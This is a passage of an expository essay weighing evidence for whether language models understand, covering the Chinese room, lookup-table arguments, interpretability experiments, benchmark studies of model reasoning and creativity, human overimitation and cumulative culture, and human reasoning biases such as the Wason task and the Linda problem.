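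The usual answer is the systems reply, which holds that Searle is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rulebook, paper and filing cabinets understands Chinese. Searle responded that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand a word of Chinese.

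Searle's response is less decisive than it looks, because he has to assume that if anything in the man understands Chinese, it must be the English-speaking man himself, which his opponents deny. If asked in English what the conversation was about, the man would say he had no idea, but if asked in Chinese, he would give a sensible account of it. He would have two sets of abilities that cannot inform each other, and defenders of the systems reply say that the second set understands.

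In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro offers a version of the reply based on the brain. He points out that Broca's area handles grammar without understanding language, and that no single neuron understands anything. If a part's failure to understand meant that the whole did not understand, people would not understand language either. This refutes the inference from part to whole, but it does not show that the room understands, since a whole can also lack what its parts lack. It also does little to answer Searle's second case, because there he claims to be the whole system.

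Searle's argument is no help in interpreting a system's answers, because it applies equally to a program that talks nonsense and to one that never makes a mistake. For Searle, understanding depends on causal powers that brains have and that a program cannot supply by itself, and no question put to the system would reveal whether it has them.

Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, describe Bender and Koller's octopus as closely related to the Chinese room. Searle's rulebook is complete from the start, so whoever wrote it can take credit for the good answers, whereas the octopus, like a language model, has to work out its rules from examples. This difference doesn't matter to Searle, but Block's case depends on where the answers come from.

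Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and sends the next line. It would pass Turing's test just by looking up replies. Any intelligence in those replies would belong to the people who wrote them, so Block concluded that there must be more to intelligence than behaving intelligently.

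Gilestro replies that the table would be larger than the observable universe, and a rough calculation supports him. Suppose a conversation is only 100 words long and that ten sensible words could come next at each point. The number of conversations is then

$$10^{100},$$

while the observable universe contains something like $10^{80}$ atoms. Nobody can build the machine.

Block's argument requires only that the machine be conceivable, so his conclusion about what intelligence is survives this reply. That conclusion is awkward for Leyton-Brown and Shoham, whose definition would credit a big enough table with understanding. When we treat good answers as evidence, however, the table's size rules out lookup alone for any real machine that answers well across an open range of questions. This removes one way of answering well without understanding from the bottom of the fraction.

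A machine could also produce a good answer by storing a great many fragments and joining them with simple rules, which is closer to what people mean by a stochastic parrot.

### How much a model can store

Gilestro extends the argument from size to actual language models. His example is Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta released for anyone to download. It has about 70 billion parameters, and each takes up two bytes in the usual format:

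$$70 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 140 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

He puts the training text at 4 to 15 terabytes and calls the estimate conservative. The model would then be 30 to 100 times smaller than the text it learned from.

His figure for the text is probably too low. Meta puts the training data at about 15 trillion tokens. An English token averages around four characters, so the text takes up roughly 60 terabytes, over 400 times the size of the 140-gigabyte model. The model's 1.12 trillion bits amount to about one bit, enough to record a single yes-or-no choice, for every 13 tokens of training text.

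The model cannot be storing all of its training text, even in compressed form. Text is full of repetition, and a good compression program can shrink English to about a ninth of its length without learning anything about the world. At that rate, 60 terabytes would shrink to nearly 7, about 48 times the size of the model. Even Gilestro's lowest estimate would leave a file three times the size of the model. The model must therefore rely heavily on regularities that cover many cases at once.

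The model can still store a lot of text word for word. One per cent of 140 gigabytes is enough for more than 2,000 uncompressed novels of 100,000 words each. Training also makes the model more likely to store passages that recur on thousands of web pages. A bank of 10,000 exam questions with worked answers, at 1,000 characters each, would take up less than a hundredth of one per cent of the model. The compression argument therefore gives no reason to dismiss the suspicion of contamination. Researchers can test that suspicion with new problems, though Gilestro dismisses it as unfalsifiable.

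Compression also doesn't guarantee that the model has found the right regularities. Adam's rule of always answering yes replaces the 99 answers with something even shorter than Wendy's rule about prime factors, but it is wrong for perfect squares. A model under pressure to save space might learn either kind of rule, and we may not be able to tell which from its accuracy on familiar questions.

### Looking past the answer

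One way to find out how a model produces its answers is to look inside it. In a 2022 experiment that Gilestro describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on records of Othello games. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. The records were only lists of moves, such as "D3, C5", with no description of the board. The network still learned to continue the lists with moves that were almost always legal.

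Li and colleagues then trained separate small programs, called probes, to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. The probes were right about 98 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for an untrained network of the same design. A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so the researchers also changed the internal activity to match a board with one disc flipped. The network switched to moves that were legal on the altered board. This is much better evidence than the probe results alone, because it shows that the network uses the representation to produce its moves.

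Gilestro thinks the experiment is hard to reconcile with the view that these systems do "mere statistics". It would be more accurate to say that statistical training produced a representation of the board. This undermines Bender and colleagues' inference from what a model was trained on to what it could contain. However, Othello is a very favourable case, because it has few squares and exact rules, and every move list determines the position completely. Ordinary text records the world far less completely.

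Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for something deeper than the current position. Kepler could predict where the planets would be, but Newton found the force behind their motion, which for two bodies of masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ is

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

The researchers trained a network to predict orbits and tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity. Their method relies on the idea that a learner given only a few examples falls back on what it already assumes. They gave the trained network a small second set of examples in which the correct output was the force on the planet at each point. A network that had based its orbit predictions on gravity should learn this task easily and predict the force correctly in new cases.

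The network predicted orbits extremely well, but the forces it predicted were wrong. When the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted those forces, they got a nonsensical law, and it differed between samples of solar systems. The accurate orbit predictions were therefore almost no evidence that the network had learned Newton's law.

This is strong evidence that the network did not learn Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it lacked understanding in general. Kepler had no law of force either, and it would be harsh to say that he understood nothing about orbits. The network's training did not reward it for representing forces, and it could predict positions without them. The test is also indirect, because a network can have knowledge and fail to apply it to a new task. The Manhattan taxi network, for example, behaved poorly but later appeared to contain an accurate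 map. Finally, this network was trained only on orbits, whereas a chatbot has read Newton's law many times, so the experiment is better evidence of what prediction produces by itself than of what chatbots know.

Vafa and colleagues also applied their method to Othello. When they trained a network to draw the board, it often made mistakes, yet the incorrect board could permit exactly the same next moves as the real one. This need not contradict Li's finding, because a network can contain information about all 64 squares and still learn a new task by relying mainly on the distinctions its original task required.

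Other researchers work only with a model's answers, but choose questions that distinguish between possible explanations for them. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o failed to complete a rhyme scheme it had just explained. An exam contains only a few of the questions one could ask about a subject, so they start by asking why passing it shows anything about the rest.

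Their answer is that people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Let $H$ be the set of ways in which people might interpret a concept, and $f^*$ the correct one. A good exam is a set of questions $S$ chosen so that

$$f \in H \ \text{ and } \ f = f^* \text{ on } S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*.$$

Anyone who misunderstands the concept in a human way will get at least one question in $S$ wrong. But a machine's interpretation may lie outside $H$, the set of human interpretations. The machine could then answer every question in $S$ correctly and still make mistakes elsewhere that no person would make, so it would pass the exam without understanding the concept.

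Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They chose 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, and asked seven models to define each one, then to recognise examples, produce their own and edit examples to fit. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time but were much less reliable at using them, a failure the researchers call pervasive.

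Whatever the experiment's numbers turn out to be, a test that works for people needs fresh justification before anyone uses it on a machine. The experiment itself is open to more doubt. Reciting a definition is a poor exam for people too, as teachers who have had a student like Mei know, so the researchers may have started with a set $S$ that was too easy. It would help to know how often people who give a correct definition also misapply it. Rhyme is also an unfavorable example for a text model, which works with written tokens and has never heard "out" or "soft". And the tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, so anyone who wants to cite the result against a current model has to rerun them.

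The last kind of test changes the symbols but keeps the problem the same. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave models an addition in a made-up code, along with the key. In one case, the question "what is the capital of France, answer in one word" meant 34825 + 6071, because "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4, "France" for the plus sign, and so on. The instructions told the model to do the calculation, so the correct answer is 40,896, not "Paris".

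The researchers used five additions and encoded each at five levels of temptation, from strings of random letters through unrelated words and harmless sentences to requests that a chatbot would normally answer. They ran each prompt ten times, for 50 attempts per model at each level. These are the percentages of correct sums.

| Model | Random letters | Unrelated words | Statement | Request for a long answer | Request for one word |
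|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 90 | 82 | 60 | 40 |
| DeepSeek r1 | 96 | 90 | 82 | 60 | 40 |

The arithmetic was the same throughout, so something about the wording made GPT-4o and r1 fail. The models rarely gave outright answers like "Paris". They usually tried the arithmetic and got it wrong, as GPT-4o did in every one of its failures. On Woodward's account, these failures count against the models because their answers changed when nothing the correct answer depends on had changed.

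De Leeuw and colleagues' own table does not support their conclusion that language models have no genuine reasoning capacity. In the hardest condition, o1 still got 47 of 50 sums right, which should count as some evidence of reasoning if failing the test counts as evidence against it. Each level has only five different sentences, so a single troublesome one can lower a model's score by 20 points. The researchers admit that "answer in one word" might test something other than handling symbols. It is an instruction, and developers train chatbots to follow instructions. GPT-4o and r1 also have identical scores at four of the five levels, which is odd enough to deserve a check against the released data.

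People are also distracted by a word's meaning. They are slower and less accurate at naming the colour of the ink when the word printed in it names another colour. The table is best read as showing which of four models from late 2024 and early 2025 could keep a word's usual meaning from interfering with its assigned one. De Leeuw and colleagues tried a few of the sentences on OpenAI's later o3 and report a case in which it answered 9,496 instead of 40,896, but one wrong sum is not enough to establish that the weakness persisted.

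### Degrees of understanding in the mechanism

All these experiments show right answers coming from quite different processes, so it makes sense to grade the processes directly. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) propose three levels of insight into structure.

Conceptual understanding is the lowest level. A model has it when a pattern in its internal activity links the many ways one thing can appear. For example, a list of symptoms activated Claude's internal representation of preeclampsia.

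Beckmann and Queloz call the next kind state-of-the-world understanding, in which the model connects its concepts into facts and keeps track of them as they change. The Othello network does this on a small scale when it updates its representation of the board after each move.

At the highest level, principled understanding, a model replaces a collection of separate facts with a mechanism that produces them all. The clearest example comes from Neel Nanda and colleagues, whose 2023 work Gilestro also cites. They trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 makes 7. The network was trained on fewer than a third of the 12,769 possible sums. It first memorised those and got the others wrong. With much more training, it began to answer the others correctly.

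Nanda and colleagues worked out what had changed. The network had come to treat each number $a$ as an angle $\theta_a$, in effect a position on a dial, and to combine two angles by a rule from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

Adding two numbers then means turning the dial twice, and going past the top subtracts 113 automatically. Before and after this change, the network gave the same right answers to the sums in its training data. Someone who tested it only on those sums could not have told whether it had memorised a list or learned a general method.

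Beckmann and Queloz do not claim that models understand as people do. When Claude adds two numbers, for instance, one mechanism estimates the total while another works out its last digit, and the model combines the two results to get the exact answer. A model may also hold a general principle alongside many shortcuts, so finding the principle does not guarantee that the model used it for a given answer.

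The lowest level may also be too easy to reach. If bringing together different appearances of one thing is enough, then a program that recognises handwritten digits has conceptual understanding of the number 7. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that a scale of degrees is meant to accommodate such cases, but a critic of language models could accept everything they report about concepts and still refuse to call it understanding. Searle would refuse at every level, because he regards a mechanism made of symbols as just more rules for manipulating symbols.

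For anyone who does not share Searle's view, mechanisms are better evidence than answers because fewer rival explanations fit them. Mechanisms are also much harder to find. Nanda's team explained one small network doing one kind of sum. Researchers have traced how large models produce particular answers, but this requires access to the models' weights, which the developers of most leading chatbots do not release.

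## How much of human thought is copied or recombined

Wendy can explain why √2 is irrational, using a proof that Greek mathematicians discovered and that reached her through generations of teachers and textbooks. The parity argument assumes that most human thinking is likewise copied from other people or put together from parts they supplied. If that is false, people and language models do not share the feature the argument relies on.

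### Copying steps that do nothing

The best-known evidence that people copy more than they need to comes from experiments with a puzzle box. In one, published by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten in 2005, an adult showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to use a stick to get a reward out of the box. *Social Learning in the Real-World*, which reports a later experiment with a similar box, describes the steps. The demonstrator slides a bolt aside to uncover a hole in the top, pushes the stick in and strikes it several times against a false ceiling. None of this affects the reward. The demonstrator then opens a door at the front and uses the stick to pull the reward out.

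When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied both the useful and the useless steps, which was sensible because they could not see what the stick was doing. When the box was transparent, they could see the stick hit the ceiling and tended to skip that step. The children copied the useless steps with both boxes. Psychologists call this overimitation, which means copying steps that plainly do nothing towards an action's goal.

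In a 2007 study, Derek Lyons and colleagues tried to stop children from copying an adult's unnecessary actions. They first taught children aged three to five to spot pointless steps, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised them for each one they found. The children still copied an adult's pointless steps in opening an unfamiliar puzzle box, even after the experimenter had told them to leave out anything silly, and even when they thought the experiment was over. Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on a new object as necessary to make it work.

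That explanation does not cover all the cases. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* reports that children copied needless actions even when they rated those actions as irrational. They may have done so to fit in or because they thought the actions were part of the game. Adults overimitate too. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* describes a version of the box for adults that included five needless actions, and *Social Learning in the Real-World* found overimitation in children and adults who did not know anyone was testing them.

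People also copy less under some conditions. Time pressure reduces overimitation, according to *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?* The paper also objects that "irrelevant" is the experimenter's judgement, and that an observer may not see that an action is irrelevant even when the box is transparent. In a study by Frick and colleagues, discussed in *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, the demonstrator circled a bottle with a piece of string, which did nothing, and then made a hook from a pipe-cleaner to get the reward. Children copied the useless step less often than in studies where the same tool was used for both steps. A child who sees one stick used on both the top and the front of a box has some reason to suspect that both uses matter.

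Researchers have found overimitation in several cultures, but it is weak evidence about human thought in general, because the experiments show only what people do when someone demonstrates one unfamiliar procedure. They are better evidence that people can understand something and still imitate it, since the school-age children understood that the step was pointless and copied it all the same.

### Skills that people inherit

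The stronger case that humans depend on copying comes from cumulative culture, the way a group's skills build up over generations. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares it to a ratchet. One person improves a tool or technique, others copy the improvement faithfully, and the next improvement starts from there. Without faithful copying, each generation would lose most of what the last had added.

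In 2007, Tomasello, Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested how clever young humans are before they have learned much from other people. They gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children did far better on social problems, such as learning a solution by watching somebody else use it. This suggests that adult humans' large advantage over chimpanzees in practical matters depends a lot on what they have learned from other people.

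In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example of how overimitation can be useful. Bitter manioc, a root that many people in the Amazon eat, releases cyanide. Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash the roots, then leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a woman who experimented would reasonably conclude that the other steps were unnecessary, but skipping them would slowly poison her family over years. Her daughter would be safer copying every step without knowing why than dropping the ones she couldn't explain.

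Researchers have suggested that other apes lack cumulative culture because they do not overimitate. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* mentions this proposal but adds that limits on what other animals can represent might explain the difference equally well.

Henrich's example also shows that people can inherit an effective skill without understanding why it works. The women who prepare the manioc need not know any chemistry, and perhaps nobody ever did, because a recipe can improve when people copy whichever families stay healthy. But someone still had to try new steps, because people who only copied would never have developed a way to make manioc safe to eat.

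### New things from old parts

People who do add something new seem to depend heavily on what is already available. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both arrived at calculus, and Darwin and Wallace at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas thought such cases showed that inventions become more or less inevitable once the necessary parts exist in a culture.

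Robert Merton, another sociologist, reported in 1961 on 264 such discoveries, some of which had as many as nine independent discoverers. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price then asked how many one would expect by chance. He imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. The probability that exactly $n$ people reach for a given apple is approximately

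$$P(n) = \frac{e^{-1}}{n!}.$$

| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Expected in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | under 1 |

Price's model fits closely up to four discoverers, and it weakens the claim that discoveries are inevitable. In the model, 368 of the apples have one picker and 368 have none, so more than a third of the available discoveries are never made. Independent discoveries can therefore be common even if no particular discovery is bound to happen. The excess in the last row suggests that a few discoveries were much easier to reach than the rest. However, Merton's list is not a random sample, and nobody knows how many discoveries had only one discoverer, so the model shows that chance could explain the pattern, but not that it did.

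Simultaneous discovery shows that discoverers rely on shared knowledge, but not that they copy the ideas they form from it. Wallace, for example, did not copy natural selection from Darwin. Both had read Malthus on population and knew a great deal about how species vary, but many of their contemporaries knew the same things and did not put them together.

Studies of patents suggest that this step is often a new combination. Hyejin Youn and colleagues (2015) analysed United States patents from 1790 to 2010, using the codes the patent office assigns to the technologies in each invention. About three-quarters of the patents had at least two codes. New codes appeared much more slowly over time, but inventors kept combining existing technologies in new ways at a steady rate.

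Brian Uzzi and colleagues (2013) did something similar with 17.9 million scientific papers. They took every pair of journals that a paper cited together and compared how often that pair occurred with how often it would occur if citations were shuffled at random:

$$z = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

A pair with a high score is conventional, and a pair with a negative score is unusual. Papers that combined mostly very conventional pairs with a few unusual ones did best, and were about twice as likely as the average paper to be among the most cited in their field.

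These methods are bound to find recombination, because new pairings are the only kind of novelty they can measure. A physicist who introduced an entirely new idea but cited the usual journals would count as conventional. An invention with no precedent gets patent codes like any other, and the office may create a new code for it only later. The studies therefore show that recombination is very common among successful inventions and papers, but they cannot rule out other kinds of novelty. They also provide little evidence about how inventors choose what to combine. Only a tiny fraction of possible combinations are useful, and picking one of those may take considerable understanding.

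### Copying and finding out

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues accept that people copy a great deal, but argue that people also seek the truth, which language models do not. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) calls these two activities transmission and truth-seeking. Transmission passes on what other people have said or done, whether or not it is accurate. Truth-seeking means working out how the world is from evidence, and revising the answer when new evidence contradicts it. Gopnik and her colleagues think of language models as a cultural technology like writing, print or the library, a very effective way of getting at what people have already discovered.

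They also think that children's copying serves truth-seeking more than the puzzle box suggests. Children tend to copy what a person meant to do and leave out apparent mistakes and failed attempts. In a 2002 experiment by György Gergely and colleagues, 14-month-old infants watched a woman switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Later, 69 per cent of the infants used their own foreheads if her hands had been free, but only 21 per cent did if she had been holding a blanket around herself, apparently because they assumed she would otherwise have used her hands. Other researchers dispute this reading and think the infants may simply have found one version easier to imitate.

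Selective copying can also be reconciled with overimitation. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that children copied friendly and unfriendly demonstrators equally at first, but favoured the friendly ones once they knew that the task had more than one solution. Copying everything may be the safest policy until a child knows more than one way to work a box, at which point she can be selective.

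Children also investigate things that nobody has demonstrated. Claire Cook, Noah Goodman and Laura Schulz found in 2011 that preschoolers who had learned that only some beads would set off a toy often pulled a joined pair apart to try each bead separately. Those who had learned that every bead worked rarely did. According to *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026), children adjust their exploration based on how well it would distinguish between the likely explanations.

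Yiu and colleagues accept that some novel outputs don't require truth-seeking. A person who knows that a short ladder reaches a low shelf can infer that a longer one reaches a higher shelf, and a language model can make this kind of inference too. They reserve "innovation" for inferences that go well beyond what is already known. The line is hard to draw because nobody can list everything in a model's training data or everything a child has seen.

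### Drawing a circle with a teapot

To test the difference, Yiu and colleagues asked people and models to do familiar jobs without the usual tool. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, choosing from a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and an irrelevant stove. The ruler is most closely associated with a compass, but only the teapot works, because a person can trace around its base. In a separate "imitation" task, participants chose which of the same objects goes best with a compass, and the right answer was the ruler.

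The participants were 42 children aged three to seven (average age 5.7) and 30 adults (average age 27.8). The children saw animations of each problem. The models received text, with the three options in each of the six possible orders, and the researchers averaged the results.

| | Which object goes with the tool? | Which object does the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children aged 3–7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
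| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

The bottom row is the best evidence for Yiu and colleagues' view. Random guessing would pick the right object a third of the time, so a score of 9 per cent means that something led the model away from the answer, most likely the association between compasses and rulers. But the same column makes it hard to believe that learning from text sets a fixed limit. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo only a few months apart, and one scored 50 points higher than the other. GPT-4 scored within ten points of the children.

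Success would not have been conclusive either. People have long drawn around cups and plates and have surely written about it, so a model could know the trick from text. Similarly, the children have handled round objects and may have traced a few.

Two years later, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, in *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with 20 new problems and made it harder by including two misleading objects instead of one. To carry water without a glass, for instance, participants could choose a plate, a fork, a swimming cap or something irrelevant. The 100 British adults averaged 85.8 per cent, GPT-3.5-turbo 38.7 per cent and GPT-4o 74.5 per cent. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to evaluate each object before choosing, it scored 85.0 per cent, almost the same as the adults.

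GPT-3.5 rejected the swimming cap on the grounds that it is designed to keep water out. That is the relevant property, but the model did not infer that a cap that keeps water out will also hold it in. GPT-4o chose the cap and explained that it was waterproof and flexible and could form a pouch. It also chose a wig to sweep the floor, on the grounds that the strands could act like bristles. A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer, but asking for them here raised the score by 11.9 points, so writing them out evidently helped.

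Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityBench*, report much worse results on a harder task. They gave ten models about 14,000 household problems that required them to name both the right object and the part of it to use. On average, the models chose the right object 51 per cent of the time, but both the right object and the right part only 19 per cent of the time. The models did better when the unusual use was less rare, as one would expect if they were relying on what people have written.

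The answer key is a serious weakness, though. GPT-5.2 generated both the problems and their answers, and when it took the test, its answers matched the key 18 per cent of the time. Inventing such a problem may be much easier than solving one. But household objects often have several parts that would do a job about equally well, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been good ones. The 19 per cent can't count as evidence of a specifically human ability until people have been scored against the same key.

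Gjerde and colleagues' experiment is therefore the better guide, and the gap with adults on it had closed by 2025. Children who cannot yet read may reach this ability by a different route, but the scores are no longer evidence that text is insufficient for it.

### Working out an unfamiliar machine

The Gopnik group's other experiments use a machine that no text described until psychologists began writing about it. This "blicket detector" lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are placed on it, and it sometimes needs two blickets at once. Children as young as four figured out how it worked by trying blocks on it. Yiu and colleagues then described the children's tests and their results to several language models, including ChatGPT and PaLM, and asked which blocks were blickets. The models failed to find the rule. In some cases they cited the group's own published articles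 as the source of their answers, which is clear evidence of contamination.

The comparison was not fully equal, because the children had chosen the tests and the models had only read about them. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much choosing the tests matters for people. The researchers renamed the blickets "nexioms" and gave adults four objects. Some adults could test any combination, while others watched a recording of someone else's tests. When the machine needed two objects together, 69 per cent of those who chose their own tests identified the right objects, against 45 per cent of those who watched. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests instead, and only 12 per cent succeeded.

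Samiei and colleagues also let six models choose their own tests. There are 16 possible sets of nexioms and two possible rules, "any of them" and "all of them", so the learner starts with 32 hypotheses. If a test reduces the number of hypotheses from $N_{\text{before}}$ to $N_{\text{after}}$, the information it provides, in bits, is

$$\log_2\frac{N_{\text{before}}}{N_{\text{after}}}.$$

Suppose the first test is a single object. If the machine lights up, about 9 hypotheses survive and the test provides 1.8 bits of information. If it stays dark, about 23 survive and the test provides only half a bit. When the machine needs two nexioms together, no single object lights it, so a learner has to think to try combinations. These are the proportions of learners who found both the rule and the objects.

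| | Either nexiom is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

In the study by Samiei and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 92 per cent on the harder rule, compared with 67 per cent for adults in general. When it succeeded, it had used 10.4 tests on average, slightly fewer than the 11.2 that successful adults used. The 24 trials were only six puzzles repeated four times each, so the exact score deserves some caution, but GPT-5 clearly did not fail the task. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally remain below the top human performers on this rule, but they defined top performers as people who got everything right, so any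 model that made a mistake would fall below them.

Most of the other models failed on the harder rule, in the way adults often do. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes work from 2025 in which language models strongly favoured the "any of them" rule, resembling adults more than young children. Samiei and colleagues tested no children, but in older studies preschoolers who only watched the evidence accepted the "all of them" rule more readily than adults did. Children may still be better than adults at this kind of task, though they have read nothing about it. It is unknown whether they would beat GPT-5 under the same conditions.

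### When training rewards answers that work

Yiu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nothing in a language model's training was designed for seeking the truth. This is right for a model that has only learned to predict text. They also doubted that training on human ratings changes much, suggesting it may be another way of transmitting what people think. That seems right too, because a rating records someone's opinion of an answer.

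The argument from Yiu and colleagues does not cover training on checked answers. A program passes or fails its tests regardless of what anyone has written about it, and a model that copies a popular mistake gets no reward. They say that reinforcement learning systems, which act and learn from the results, come closer to truth-seeking than text predictors do. By their own criterion, a model trained on checked answers does more than imitate.

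A critic can reply that the training merely selects among things the model had already learned to say. There is a way to test this. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each independent attempt has a probability $p = 0.01$ of success, a single attempt nearly always fails, but at least one of 256 attempts succeeds 92 per cent of the time. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training on checked answers. The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but with enough attempts the original versions solved as many problems or more. The training seems to have made those models produce correct answers more often, without enabling them to solve new problems. Researchers at Nvidia reported the same year that longer training produced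 solutions to problems that the original model never solved, even with many attempts. Both groups used models far smaller than the leading ones, so it is unclear which result applies to current systems.

Even if we accept Yue's result, selecting ideas by their results is a way of responding to the world, wherever the ideas came from. People also find ideas by producing many and keeping the few that work. Wallace's materials were second-hand, but his use of them was a discovery partly because he kept the combination that fitted the evidence.

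This training differs from a child's exploration mostly in who decides what to investigate and what becomes of the answer. Developers choose the problems and write the checker. This works best for mathematics and software, where a program can recognise success, and much less well for finding out whether a friend is upset or why a plant died. The preschoolers with the beads had no checker. They noticed for themselves that they did not know which bead worked and thought of a way to find out. GPT-5 also chose informative tests, but only after the researchers had given it a machine and told it to work out the rule.

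The child also needs only a handful of trials to learn, while training a model on checked answers takes an enormous number of attempts. A model can learn quickly within a conversation, as GPT-5 did with the nexioms, but the conversation doesn't change its weights. Unless the surrounding software saves what the model found, the model will have to work out the same machine from the beginning the next time someone asks.

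## Human biases and invented explanations, and their counterparts in language models

In Samiei and colleagues' experiment, a third of the adults who chose their own tests failed to work out the machine's harder rule. Adults do even worse on some problems that need only a little logic, and they often give sincere but false explanations of how they reached their answers, which psychologists call confabulations. If these failings don't show that people lack understanding, a critic needs some further reason to claim that they show a language model lacks it.

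### Four cards and a rule

Peter Wason, a British psychologist, devised the most famous of these problems in 1966. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Someone claims that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether this is true?

Most people choose D and 3, but the right answer is D and 7. The rule has the form "if $p$, then $q$", and only a card with $p$ and without $q$ can break it. The 7 would be such a card if it had a D on its back. Turning over the 3 cannot test the rule, because a D on its back would fit the rule and the rule does not cover other letters.

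*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a familiar version with the same logic. Each card stands for a person, with their drink on one side and their age on the other, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

| | Abstract card | Person | Check the other side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ is true | D | drinking beer | Yes |
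| $p$ is false | F | drinking soda | No |
| $q$ is true | 3 | aged 25 | No |
| $q$ is false | 7 | aged 16 | Yes |

In the drinking-age version of the Wason selection task, hardly anyone would bother to check what the 25-year-old is drinking. Richard Griggs and James Cox reported in 1982 that nearly three-quarters of their students in Florida solved this version, while none solved an abstract one. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual success rate on the abstract version below 10 per cent. Mathematical training helps less than one might expect. In a study cited by Lampinen and colleagues, fewer than half of the mathematics students and professional mathematicians could solve the abstract version.

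In the version with letters and numbers, people have to find out whether a rule is true, but in the version with drinkers they take the rule for granted and look for someone breaking it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the easier task rather than the familiar content.

Wason first thought people were looking for cards that would confirm the rule. Jonathan Evans found a simpler explanation by adding the word "not" to the rule. If the rule is "if D, then not 3", a D with a 3 would break it, so the right cards are D and 3. People still tend to choose those two cards, and this time they are right. They seem to pick whichever cards the rule mentions, a habit psychologists call matching bias.

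### Linda and the believable conclusion

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the Linda problem in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Is it more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement? Of 142 students, 85 per cent chose the second answer. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so if $T$ means that Linda is a bank teller and $F$ that she is a feminist,

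$$P(T \text{ and } F) = P(T)\,P(F \mid T) \le P(T).$$

If there is a 5 per cent chance that Linda is a bank teller, and a 90 per cent chance that a bank teller like her is a feminist, there is a 4.5 per cent chance that she is both. Judging that she is more likely to be both than to be a bank teller is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people who made this mistake were judging how closely each description resembled Linda.

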